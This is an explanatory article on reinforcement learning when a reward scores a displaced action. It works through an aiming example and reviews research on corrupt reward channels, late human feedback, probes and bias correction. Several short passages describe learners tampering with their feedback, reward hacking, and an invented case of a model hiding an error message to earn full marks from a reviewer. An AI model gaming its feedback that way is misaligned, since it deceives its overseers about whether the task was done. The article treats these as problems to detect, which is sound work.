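# Learning from a reward known to be biased because it scores something other than the action taken

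## Rewards that score something other than the action taken

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns by trial and error. The learner takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. It isn't shown the right action, whereas in supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, every training example comes with its correct answer. The reward that follows an action is almost all the learner finds out about it.

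Learning from rewards depends on each reward scoring the action that the learner took. Sometimes the reward scores a different action, because a scoring device is misaligned by ten degrees, for example, or because a human trainer presses the button a moment late and her mark is applied to the next action. The displacement is the systematic difference between the action the learner took (the taken action) and the action the reward scores (the scored action). The people who run the training often know about the displacement, because they have measured the device or know how long a person takes to press a button. The problem has no settled name, and relevant work is scattered across robotics, language model training and experiments on human movement.

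### How a reward changes a policy

A learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action open to it. Policy-gradient methods adjust these probabilities directly. REINFORCE, one of the earliest, dates from 1992, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training with human judgements, treats its components as still relevant to modern algorithms and sketches a version for language models. When each trial consists of a single action, the update is:

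θ ← θ + η · r · ∇θ log πθ(a)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, πθ(a) for the probability that the policy gives to action a, r for the reward, and η for a small positive step size. The last factor is the direction in which θ must move to make a more probable. A large r means a large step in that direction. The effect, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it, is that actions with high returns become more probable and actions with low returns less so. (The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, and it takes the place of r in tasks with many steps.)

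The formula has no term for whether the reward r scores the action a. The programmer pairs each reward with an action, and the calculation runs without error even when the pairing is wrong.

Rewards can be wrong through noise, which averages out over many trials, or through bias, which remains after averaging. Much of the work in policy-gradient training is aimed at reducing noise. One standard method, described in Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to subtract a baseline, a typical reward, from r, so that an action gains probability only if it did better than usual. Subtracting a constant c leaves the average update unchanged, because the subtracted term averages to c · Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = c · ∇ Σ π(a), which is zero since probabilities always sum to 1.

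The same algebra shows that some bias is harmless. If a scorer adds half a point to every score, the average update doesn't change. A displacement does more damage because the error it adds to the reward varies by action.

Textbooks also use "bias" in a narrower sense that can mislead here. When Murphy calls an estimate of the return unbiased but high in variance, he means that it is right on average about the rewards the learner receives. An estimate can be unbiased in this sense even if every one of those rewards scores an action other than the one taken.

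### An aiming task with the scoring ten degrees off

Suppose that the learner chooses an angle a and fires at a target. The designer wants shots at 0 degrees, the intended target. The true reward, meaning how good an action is by the designer's intention, is therefore highest at 0. But the scoring device has slipped round by b = 10 degrees, and the observed reward, the number that the learner receives, follows a different rule:

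observed reward for a = true reward of (a − b)

A shot at 10 is scored as if it were at 0, and a shot at 0 is scored as if it were at −10. The observed reward therefore peaks at 10, so 10 is the target under this scoring.

Suppose the reward is also coarse, meaning that it has few possible values, here 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. A shot counts as a hit if it lands within 3 degrees of the scored target, between 7 and 13. The learner's shots also scatter around its aim in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, so about two thirds land within 4 degrees of the aim. When the learner aims at 0, a shot has to stray at least 7 degrees toward the scored target to count, and only about 4 in 100 do. The right-hand column below gives the hit rates that an accurate device, with its window centred on 0, would record.

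| Aim | Observed hit rate | True hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| 5° | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10° | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 15° | 0.29 | 0.001 |

The policy-gradient update can be applied to a policy that draws its aims from a bell curve with mean m and a spread s of 2 degrees. The last factor in the formula is then (a − m)/s². Each hit pulls m towards the aim that produced it, and a miss leaves m unchanged. When m is 0, the upward pull is much stronger than the downward pull, because an aim of +2 scores about 10 per cent of the time and an aim of −2 about 1 per cent. The net pull is upward at every mean below 10. At 10 it is zero, because aims of 8 and 12 each score 49 per cent of the time and their pulls cancel, so an uninformed learner settles there. If it then aims at 10 every time, it hits the intended target with 4 per cent of its shots.

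More practice makes this worse, if anything. With 100 shots at each aim, the learner will count roughly 4 hits when aiming at 0 and 55 when aiming at 10, give or take 2 and 5. With 10,000 shots at each, it will count about 400 and 5,500, give or take 20 and 50. The noise in the hit rates is now very small, so the learner can be sure that 10 beats 0 by 51 percentage points, although by the designer's standard 0 beats 10 by the same margin. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that when learners can corrupt their own feedback, a standard algorithm succeeds at optimising the reward it receives and fails only from the designer's point of view.

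From hits and misses alone, no algorithm or amount of practice can distinguish a target at 0 with a displacement of 10 from a target at 10 with no displacement, because both produce the same pattern of hits and misses for every aim. The learner therefore has to get the value of b from somewhere other than the reward.

The fault is also hard to spot from outside. The displacement is a constant ten degrees, but the error in the hit rate varies with the aim, from 51 points too low at an aim of 0 to 51 points too high at an aim of 10. The error is zero at an aim of 5, so someone who tested the scoring device only with shots aimed there would find nothing wrong.

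### Displacement in space, in time, in belief and by design

People respond to a spatial displacement, like the one in the aiming task, much as the simple learner does. For *Implicit reward-based motor learning* (2023), van Mastrigt, Tsay and colleagues had people reach for a visible target with the hand hidden from view. A pleasant sound meant a hit and a buzz meant a miss. Over 500 trials, the experimenters gradually moved the zone that counted as a hit away from the target, by a total of 7.5 degrees for one group and 25 for another. By the end, the median reach was 7.1 degrees off target in the small-shift group and 23.7 in the large-shift group. Everyone in the small-shift group had followed the zone, yet 60 per cent of them said afterwards that nobody had altered the feedback. In the large-shift group, only 70 per cent ended up in the zone, and four people drifted the wrong way.

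A trainer who reacts late ends up scoring a later action than the one she judged. If a robot acts five times a second and its trainer needs 0.4 seconds to judge a move and press a button, her praise for a good turn arrives two actions later, when the robot may be heading for a wall. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this problem for TAMER, a method of learning from a person's live evaluations, in which the learner is uncertain which time step an evaluation refers to.

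Reinforcement learning routinely handles a different kind of delayed reward. A chess program rewarded only at the end of a game can share that reward among all its moves, since any of them may have contributed to the result. A trainer's reward instead judges one moment, so the learner draws the wrong lesson if it credits the reward to another. TAMER treats the reward as a judgement of one moment, and according to *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), it maximises immediate reward on the assumption that the trainer has already taken the future into account.

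Evaluators can also be mistaken about what happened. For example, a language model asked to repair a program might suppress an error message without fixing the underlying fault. A reviewer who runs the program and sees no error might then give the model the full marks that a real repair would deserve.

This invented case fits the general definition of human feedback in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024). Under that definition, feedback assigns a value to a target, which is the behaviour being valued, and a training system has to infer both from whatever the person clicked, said or did. The target can be observed or hypothetical, and a hypothetical target might be a goal that a robot should have reached. The reviewer's target is also hypothetical, though she does not know it. She assigns the right value to the wrong target,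 and much the same happens with the late trainer and the slipped scoring device.

Finally, a designer may separate the scored action from the taken one on purpose. Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval as a defence against learners that tamper with their feedback. In this method, the supervisor scores an action drawn separately from the one the learner carries out. The training program records which action was scored and credits that one, so the separation itself is not misleading.

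### Where knowledge of the bias can sit

A displacement of known size is a fairly mild form of corruption. Uesato and colleagues cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that learning is impossible if the corruption can take any form. For example, a device that recorded a hit for every shot would make learning impossible because its output would not depend on aim. The slipped device still gives different results for different aims, and anyone who knows b can correct for the displacement. But that knowledge has to enter the training process through a correction by the designer, the learner's model of the signal, or what someone tells the trained policy.

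The most direct correction is the designer's. In the aiming task, she can turn the scoring device back by ten degrees. If she can't adjust the device, she can record each result under an aim ten degrees lower, so that a hit from a shot aimed at 10 counts in favour of 0. The learner doesn't need to know about the bias. One version of TAMER, given in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, similarly handles trainers whose feedback comes late by crediting each mark to the situation and action two steps earlier.

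A learner with a model of the signal receives the raw rewards and a description of how they are produced. It might use the equation above, with b = 10, to work out the true reward from the observed rewards. A model suits cases in which the designer knows the displacement only roughly. For trainers who respond late, the model can be a probability distribution over delays, which spreads the credit for each mark over several recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to mean each one. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) describes a method that obtains such distributions from the trainers themselves. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) calls the best choice of distribution unclear and largely unexplored, and reports that researchers often use a flat one that ends at the average human reaction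 time. A distribution that the designer fixes in advance and the learner never revises differs little from a correction.

Someone could tell the policy, in a note added to its input, that the scoring is ten degrees off and that it should aim at 0. The note changes the information on which the policy bases its choice, but not the rewards or the update rule. If the policy complies and aims at 0, it scores with 4 shots in 100, and it scores more often whenever it happens to try a higher aim. Further training on the same rewards therefore draws it back towards 10, despite the note.

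People do not simply switch to the correct action when told that the feedback may be wrong, either. After the training phase, van Mastrigt and colleagues told participants that the feedback might have been misaligned and asked them to reach straight for the target, this time without hit-or-miss feedback. The median reach still erred in the trained direction, by 3.4 degrees in the small-shift group and 2.2 degrees in the large-shift group. These figures exclude participants who admitted to aiming elsewhere.

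### Why a correct learner scores lower

One consequence of all this tends to surprise people: a learner that corrects properly will receive less observed reward than one that does not correct at all. In the aiming task the corrected learner aims at 0, and the device credits it with 4 hits in 100. The uncorrected learner collects 55. (While it is still gathering data, the corrected learner may go on firing at 10, because those shots carry the information about 0. The drop then shows only once it acts on what it has learned.)

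Anyone who judges training by observed reward will mistake the better learner for a failure, and anyone who saves the highest-scoring of several versions will save the wrong one. Uesato and colleagues expect the same pattern with tampering, where the actions to be unlearned earn higher observed feedback and lower true feedback than the alternatives. The pattern also occurs in reward hacking, in which a learner finds behaviour that earns reward without serving the designer's purpose. However, if the designer repairs the signal before it reaches the learner, by turning the device back, observed reward rises with learning as usual.

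Knowing b lets us predict that the slipped device should record about 4 hits in 100 if the correction has worked. A learner that still scores 29 is therefore not aiming at 0. But a low score doesn't prove success, because an aim of 20 also scores 4 in 100. Somebody has to look at where the shots land to tell the two aims apart.

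## Finding out what the signal scores and how far it is off

In the aiming task, hits and misses alone determine only the sum of the target's position and the displacement. The same hits and misses would fit a target at 0 with a displacement of 10, a target at 4 with a displacement of 6, or a target at 10 with no displacement.

To tell the target and the displacement apart, a designer needs to know one of them from another source. If she knows that the target is at 0, she can train an uninformed learner until it settles, then work out the displacement from where it settles. Usually she doesn't know the target, because she is using a reward only because she can't write down the right action. She then has to find out about the scoring some other way.

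### The corrupt reward model

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turned this ambiguity into a theorem. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each state. They add a corruption function C, which converts the true reward of a state into the observed one:

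observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

The function C can differ from state to state. The paper's example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. In that state, C returns the maximum reward whatever the true reward is, and in all other states it leaves the reward unchanged. The aiming task also fits the model if "has just fired at 10 degrees" counts as a state.

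A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy for the world it is in. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. A state worth r in the first world is worth 1 − r in the second, and the second world's corruption function reverses the flip, so the observed rewards are the same in both. A policy therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and it loses in one whatever true reward it gains in the other. For example, if two states have observed rewards of 1 and 0, a policy that spends 90 per cent of its time in the first state loses 10 per cent of the available reward if the observed rewards are true, and 90 per cent if the true rewards are the mirror image. A policy that splits its time evenly loses half in either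 case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

To make learning possible again, Everitt and colleagues assume that the designer has made some states safe, such as those in a laboratory, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They then construct tasks that meet both conditions, in which good states are plentiful and the learner can reach any state and stay there. Even in these tasks, an ordinary learner that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward can miss nearly all the true reward it could have earned, because it picks the state that looks best on the evidence and cannot find out whether that state is corrupt.

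They also propose a fallback called quantilisation, in which the learner chooses at random among the states with high observed rewards instead of taking the highest. If at most one state in 1,000 is corrupt and good states are plentiful, the average loss is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this depends on corrupt states being rare among the high-scoring states. In the aiming task, all the high-scoring aims lie around 10, so choosing at random among those that score above 29 per cent only spreads the learner's aim between 5 and 15.

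The slipped device gives the wrong hit rate at nearly every aim, so counting corrupt states doesn't help with a displacement. But one rule with one unknown number, b, accounts for all the errors. Everitt and colleagues note that their results don't apply when the exact relation between observed and true reward is known, because the designer can then define an uncorrupted reward. In the aiming task, the designer knows everything about that relation except b, so she needs to measure b.

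### Trusted checks, how many and where

Suppose a technician can sight along the scoring device and measure the angle between its centre and the intended target. Single readings have a standard deviation of 6 degrees. The average of n independent readings has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of 6/√n degrees, so 36 readings estimate the angle to within about 1 degree. The right-hand column below shows how often the corrected learner hits the intended target if the correction is off by one standard error. With a perfect correction, the rate would be 0.55.

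| Readings | Standard error | True hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3° | 0.43 |
| 9 | 2° | 0.49 |
| 36 | 1° | 0.53 |
| 144 | 0.5° | 0.54 |

The technician gains very little by taking more than 36 readings. Averaging also removes only the scatter. If her reference mark is 3 degrees out, it shifts every reading by 3 degrees, and 3,600 readings are hardly better than 36.

Often nobody can inspect the scorer, but a trusted observer can examine some of the outcomes and say which were true hits. Suppose the displacement is either 10 or 0. The observer watches ten shots aimed at 0 and concludes that the displacement is 10 if she sees three or more true hits. At that aim, the true hit rate is 55 per cent if the displacement is 10 and 4 per cent if it is 0, so she will be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time in either case. She would learn nothing from ten shots aimed at 5, because the true hit rate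 there is 29 per cent for both displacements.

Where the checks fall can matter more than how many there are. Zhang, Ren and colleagues found this in one of the simulations in *Stable but Wrong* (2026), where a model searched a five-dimensional space for valuable regions. After 332 observations, the model ranked a broad region A above a narrow region B, although B was slightly better (an average of 0.73 against 0.67). They then added a few true values and refitted the model. Ten values from random places corrected the ranking in none of 19 runs. One value from near B corrected it in 13 runs, and five from near B corrected it in all 19.

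The researchers also built a second world with the same 332 observations in which A really was better, and the added values never overturned the correct ranking. They knew which two regions to compare and kept only runs in which the model preferred A, so these figures aren't detection rates. The model's error also came from an overlooked region, not a displaced reward.

### Probe actions of known worth

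To probe the device, the designer has the learner take an action whose true worth she already knows and checks what the device records. If she knows that the target is at 0, she expects 55 hits in 100 from shots aimed there. A count of 4 shows that the device has slipped, but the displacement could be 10 or −10 degrees. She then has the learner aim at 5. The device records 29 hits in 100, which fits a displacement of 0 or 10, and only 10 fits both results.

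Once she knows roughly where the scored target lies, she learns most from shots aimed where the hit-rate curve is steep. Five degrees from the scored target, each further degree changes the hit rate by about 7.5 percentage points. A single hit or miss has a standard deviation of about 45 points, so one shot is about as informative as a reading of the displacement with a standard deviation of 45/7.5 = 6 degrees, and 36 shots again determine the displacement to about 1 degree. The curve is flat at the centre of the scored target, so she learns almost nothing about a small displacement from shots there.

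Probes work on human scorers too. A team that trains a language model on reviewers' marks can include programs whose faults the team already knows. The reviewers should not be able to recognise these programs, because they may mark them more carefully than the rest.

### A second scorer with a different bias

Adding a second scoring device shows the designer only the difference between the two devices' displacements. If one gives its best scores at 10 degrees and the other at 4, their displacements differ by 6 degrees, but they could be 10 and 4, 6 and 0, or 0 and −6. She needs to know something else about one of the devices to work out which is right, if either is.

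A learner can work out the true reward if it knows the largest number of devices that could have slipped and has more than twice that many devices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner observes a state's reward only from within that state, so no other observation can contradict a corrupt reward. Everitt and colleagues consider a learner that can observe the same reward from several states, at most q of which give false reports. It can determine the true reward from one observation in a safe state, or from observations in more than 2q other states, because a majority of those must be correct. If at most one device could have slipped, three are enough.

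The vote fails if the scorers share a bias. Three devices bolted to the same crooked frame will agree on the wrong target, as will three reviewers who hold the same false belief about what a program does. Everitt and colleagues assume that errors depend on where the learner is when it makes the observation. They consider this plausible for faulty sensors but say other assumptions probably suit human misjudgements better.

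### Instrumental variables

When nobody can check the scores, economists can use an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts the actions but is unrelated to the error in the reward. *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2021) builds such variables into Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state.

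The first example is a delivery platform that sets bonuses for its riders. The true reward is θSA − ½A², where S is the number of users, A the size of the bonus and θ the effectiveness of bonuses. Riders on high bonuses coax customers into giving good ratings, so the observed reward is too high by βA² on average. If the platform sets its bonus at k times the number of users and estimates θ by regression, it gets θ + βk. It then uses this estimate as its new k, collects more data and estimates again.

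With θ = 0.25 and β = 0.5, a platform that starts from the correct policy (k = 0.25) gets estimates of 0.375, 0.44 and 0.47, and settles at θ/(1 − β) = 0.5, twice the correct value. Li and colleagues call the extra error that comes from acting on biased estimates reinforcement bias. Ordinary exploration doesn't remove it, because the rewards for exploratory actions are biased too.

To correct the bias, the algorithm first regresses the features that describe the state and action on the instrument, which isolates the part of the behaviour that the instrument explains. It then uses only that part to set the direction in which it updates its value estimates. An error that varies with the action would normally keep pushing the estimates the same way, but because the instrument is uncorrelated with the error, the push averages to zero.

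A valid instrument must also have a strong effect on the action, and it can affect the next state only through the current state and action. Li and colleagues give the example of share buybacks. Managers respond to market sentiment, which also distorts the returns used as the reward. A company that narrowly misses an earnings target has a separate motive for a buyback, so near misses can serve as an instrument. Earlier states and actions sometimes qualify too, but older ones are more weakly linked to the current action, and weak instruments introduce their own bias.

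Instrumental variables can't correct the error from a slipped scoring device, because that error depends only on the aim, and anything that changes the aim generally changes the error too. The same problem seems to arise with the delivery platform, where the average error depends only on the bonus. Instrumental variables suit cases like the buybacks, where a third factor affects both the action and the error.

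### When only some of the feedback is biased

Sometimes the scoring is off in only part of the cases, and nobody knows which part. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a single-author working paper, tries to calculate how much data a learner then needs. The learner meets situations at random and can ask an evaluator which of two actions is better. In a share α of the situations, the hard ones, the answers are biased by an amount ε. In the rest they are coin flips. There are two possible worlds, whose true rewards differ only in the hard situations, and γ is the average loss from following the policy that suits the wrong world. For a learner that sees n situations and doesn't know which are hard, Gaikwad derives:

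expected loss ≥ (γ/4) · exp(−n · α · κ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε), or about 8ε² when ε is small

If 5 per cent of situations are hard and ε is 0.1, this bound implies that the learner needs at least about 800 situations to reduce its loss to 1 per cent of γ.

Gaikwad then adds an oracle that flags the hard situations. The learner queries the evaluator only about those and follows the majority answer. It needs about ln(γ/η)/(2αε²) situations to bring the expected loss down to η. With the same numbers, that is about 4,600 situations, 230 of them hard.

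The two bounds do not prove that a learner without the oracle needs more situations than one with it, because 4,600 is more than 800. The oracle's clearest benefit is that it saves the evaluator time, since she answers 230 questions and can skip the other 4,370. A learner that took a simple majority over every situation would get 19 random answers for each informative one, and by the same calculation would need about 92,000 answers.

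A more serious problem with the proof is how the paper defines the bias. In a hard situation the answers favour the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. If ε is 0.1, and action X is better in the first world and action Y in the second, the answers favour X 60 per cent of the time in the first world. In the second they favour Y 40 per cent of the time, and so also favour X 60 per cent of the time. The two worlds produce identical answers, like the target at 0 with a displacement of 10 and the target at 10 with none, so the majority vote can't separate them, even with the oracle. The lower bound is still true, but much too optimistic, because no amount of data reduces the loss.

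The calculations work if the answers favour the better action with probability ½ + ε in both worlds. But then the feedback is noisy, not misleading, and a learner that follows the majority will do well. If the feedback is misleading, the oracle must give the direction of the bias as well as its location, so that the learner can reverse the answers. Anyone who suspects that 5 per cent of the feedback is biased should therefore use trusted labels on those cases to find the direction of the bias.

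The setup also makes the learner's task easier because the procedure with the oracle only has to choose between two policies worked out in advance. The paper describes simulations to illustrate the bounds, but the simulation section contains only protocols, with no results.

### Estimating the perturbation during training

Some methods estimate an unknown perturbation from the observed rewards alone, avoiding the impossibility theorem by making assumptions about the errors. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) divide the range of rewards into bins and assume that a true reward in any given bin has a fixed probability of being observed in each bin, including its own. A neural network, the critic, learns how often each bin is observed for a given state, action and next state. The training program treats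 the most frequent bin as the true one and moves the observed reward into it.

If the number of bins is unknown, the program trains several critics, each with a different number of bins. The critics' prediction error rises as the number of bins increases, and levels off once it matches the number in the perturbation. The program uses the critic at which the error levels off.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, using three different numbers of bins and randomly moving between 10 and 70 per cent of the rewards into other bins. The method came first, or within 5 per cent of first, in 44 of the 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. The version that had to infer the number of bins also did so in 44.

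The method can work even when 70 per cent of rewards are wrong, because the wrong ones are spread evenly over the other bins. With six bins, 30 per cent of the rewards stay in the true bin and each of the other five receives 14 per cent, so the true bin is still the most frequent.

A displacement instead concentrates the errors at certain aims. At an aim of 0, most shots are true hits, but the slipped device records 96 misses in 100. The critic would treat "miss" as the true reward and change the remaining 4 hits to misses. The device also violates the assumption that errors depend only on the true reward. Aims of −5 and 5 have the same true hit rate, 29 per cent, but the device records a hit rate of 0.1 per cent for one and 29 per cent for the other. A good result with this critic is therefore not evidence that a constant displacement has been removed.

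### Checking that the bias is still known

A measurement of the reward's error can go out of date because the scorer changes, or because the policy moves to actions for which nobody has measured the error. On the delivery platform, the observed reward is too high by βA², so doubling the bonus quadruples the error. Training can also move a learner towards the biased cases. Gaikwad shows that if the learned reward gives biased situations above-average scores, their share grows as selection for high scores gets stronger. That result doesn't depend on the faulty comparison of the two worlds.

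The designer should therefore repeat the measurement as the policy changes, using actions the current policy takes. Detecting a change takes more readings than measuring the displacement once. If she compares two rounds of 36 readings, and each round's average has a standard error of 1 degree, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 degrees, so she can reliably detect only a drift of about 3 degrees or more. To detect a drift of 1 degree with the same confidence, she needs about 288 readings in each round.

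These measurements are needed even when training goes smoothly. Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple class of problems that adding a constant bias to every update still lets learning converge, but to the wrong point. They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems after multiplying the final answers to questions about percentages, ratios and fractions by 1.25. The training loss, which measures the mismatch with the supplied answers, fell from 0.24 to 0.007 and levelled off. Accuracy on the affected questions fell from 67 per cent to 6 per cent, while accuracy on the others fell only from 77 per cent to about 70. This was supervised training, but training on biased rewards can look just as smooth.

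Their reinforcement learning experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which they first trained for a million steps on the true reward. In one experiment they then reversed the sign of the advantage, the estimate of how much better an action did than expected, with probability p. After another million steps, the true return had fallen by 21 per cent with p = 0.3, by 84 per cent with p = 0.5 and by 98 per cent with p = 0.7. On average, this multiplies the advantage by 1 − 2p, so the signal is weaker but has the correct sign at 0.3, and has the wrong sign at 0.7. At 0.5 it averages zero, so the damage there comes from noise rather than bias.

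The other experiment subtracted 1 from every reward. The true return fell from an average of 3,193 over five runs to between 1,862 and 2,250 after a further 250,000 to one million steps, a drop of 30 to 42 per cent. The policy kept updating, and training showed no numerical breakdown.

A constant shift can change which policy is best in Hopper because an episode ends when the robot falls. Subtracting 1 from every reward penalises the robot for each step it stays up, exactly cancelling the 1 point per step that the standard reward gives for staying upright. In a task of fixed length, every policy would lose the same total, so the best policy would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues say that the shift does not change the sign of the advantage, but this is guaranteed only if every action leaves the same number of steps remaining.

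In theory, the shift can have a lasting effect on which policy is best only through episode length. It is less clear whether this explains the measured drop. Hopper episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so the trained robot earned at least 3.2 points per step before the shift and would still have earned at least 2.2 after it. Falling over early would therefore still have reduced its total observed reward.

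The sudden change may also have done damage, because the training algorithm, PPO, relies on learned forecasts of future reward, and the shift made these up to 100 points too high until they adjusted. The experiment had no control group that continued on the true reward, so the return might have fallen without any shift. The paper also doesn't report episode lengths.

HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, could help separate these explanations because, as Chen and colleagues point out, its episodes always run to the step limit. If the shift matters only through episode length, a HalfCheetah trained with the shift should do as well as one that continues on the true reward. If it falls behind at first and then recovers, the forecasts are the more likely cause.

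## What happens to the bias when the signal is a pass mark or a ranking

Some distortions of a reward need no correction because they don't change which action earns the most. The simplest is a constant added to every score. This is harmless in the aiming task, but it can change the best policy when episodes vary in length, as with the Hopper robot.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the constant as a case of potential-based shaping, a standard way of giving a learner hints. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

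F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The learner gains a state's potential on entering the state and loses that potential on leaving, so over an episode the added terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state. That remainder is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

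The cancellation works only if the episode's final state has a potential of zero. A constant c on every step corresponds to a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every other state, so the last step would need an addition of c/(1 − γ) instead of c. If c is −1 and γ is 0.99, that final penalty is −100, the discounted total the robot would have received from that step on if the episode had continued forever. Without it, a robot that ends the episode by falling avoids the remaining penalties.

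The guarantee covers the best policy but not how long the learner takes to find it. Müller and Kudenko gave a learner in a 25-by-25 grid the true value of each state as its potential, and varied only the learner's initial estimates. It found the route quickly when the estimates started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change which action is best if each trial has one action and each action always gets the same score. With noisy scores, the best action can change. Suppose action A always scores 5, while action B scores 0 or 9 with equal probability. A has the higher average, 5 against 4.5, but if a judge squares the scores, B has the higher average, 40.5 against 25. Tasks with several steps have the same problem even without noise. Scores of 3 and 3 have a higher total than 5 and 0, but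 their squares have a lower total, 18 against 25.

A displacement belongs to neither of these harmless classes. Each trial in the aiming task ends after one shot, so a potential would add the same amount to the reward for every aim, but the slipped device's error depends on the aim. The displacement also changes how the aims rank.

### Scores, hits and comparisons all peak at 10

Replacing the score with a pass mark or a ranking doesn't remove the displacement. The table below shows what the slipped device would record under three kinds of signal. The first is the squared distance between the shot and the scored target, where lower is better. The second is the hit rate from before. The third is which of two shots, one aimed at 10, landed nearer to the scored target.

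| Aim | Average squared distance | Hit rate | Comparisons won against an aim of 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 116 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 5° | 41 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 10° | 16 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 15° | 41 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

An aim of 10 is best under all three signals, but they differ in how easily someone could notice the fault. Suppose the designer sees a shot land at 1 degree. If the device reports the shot as 9 degrees too low, the scored target must be at 10. If it reports only a distance of 9, the target could be at 10 or −8. A miss rules out only the targets within 3 degrees of the shot, and she would need about 36 well-placed shots to locate the target to within a degree. A designer who knows that the target belongs at 0 would therefore notice the fault from one signed reading, but she could see many misses and blame the learner's aim.

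Comparisons remove some biases. If a reviewer marks everything two points too low, or is more generous on easy questions than on hard ones, both answers to a question get the same error and it cancels. Any distortion of her scale that preserves the order of marks also has no effect, because only the order counts. Errors that differ between the two answers remain, such as those caused by a preference for longer answers. A displacement also remains. On the slipped device, an aim of 10 beats an aim of 0 in 93 per cent of comparisons, whereas on an accurate device 0 would beat 10 just as often.

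Comparisons can mislead even when the scorer is accurate, because they record which action scored higher but not by how much. If one action always scores 5 and another scores 6 on 60 per cent of trials and 0 on the rest, the second wins 60 per cent of comparisons although its average score is 3.6.

### When the displacement varies from shot to shot

The right correction is 10 degrees under any of these signals if the displacement is constant, but it depends on the signal if the displacement varies. Suppose the intended target is at 0 and, for each shot, the scored target is at 0 with probability 0.7 and at 20 with probability 0.3. The average displacement is then 6 degrees.

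If the reward is minus the squared distance, aiming at a gives an average loss of 0.7a² + 0.3(20 − a)², plus a constant 16 for the scatter of the shots. This is smallest at a = 6, the mean of the two positions. If the reward is a hit within 3 degrees, aiming at 6 scores only 15 per cent of the time, while aiming at 0, the mode (the most frequent position), scores 38 per cent of the time. Aiming between the two positions reduces the largest errors but puts most shots more than 3 degrees from either position.

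A designer who corrects by the average displacement, crediting each result to an aim 6 degrees lower, will get the right answer with squared distances. With hits and misses, the same correction will train the learner to aim at −6, where it hits the intended target with 21 per cent of its shots instead of 55, so she should make no correction for this signal. If anything within 15 degrees counted as a hit, the best aim would be about 9, beyond the mean displacement of 6. The narrow window also creates a second, lower peak at 20, where 16 per cent of shots score, and a policy-gradient learner that starts nearby can get stuck there.

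Where people aim also depends on which signal they get. In *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* (Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues, 2017), ninety people each made 500 reaches towards a target without seeing their hand. On every reach, the computer shifted an unseen cursor sideways from the hand by a random amount drawn from a skewed distribution. Participants would minimise their squared error by aiming 5.4 mm to one side of the displayed target, and would hit it most often by aiming 10.7 mm to that side.

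One group of thirty learned only whether the cursor had hit the target. When it did, the target doubled in size, a pleasant sound played and they earned two Canadian cents. They settled close to the aim that maximises hits, with a confidence interval from 7.1 to 10.8 mm. A second group saw only a dot where the cursor had passed the target, and they settled near the aim that minimises squared error. The third group received both kinds of feedback and did the same as the second, although this meant fewer hits and less money.

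An earlier experiment, in which thirty people made 2,000 reaches each, also found no effect of adding hit feedback to visible errors. However, the results match the theory only for group averages. The best aim for hitting the target depends on how much a person's reaches scatter, but Cashaback and colleagues found no relation between scatter and aim among participants who were told only whether they hit or missed.

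### Correcting for known error rates

Pass marks can also be wrong at random. Let e0 be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that pass, and e1 the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that fail. If a share q of the answers is right, the average mark is:

q(1 − e1) + (1 − q)e0 = e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)q

Solving for q gives a corrected mark, where s is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

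corrected mark = (s − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1)

If a grader fails 10% of right answers and passes 10% of wrong ones, the corrected reward is 1.125 for a pass and −0.125 for a fail. Over many trials, these rewards average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

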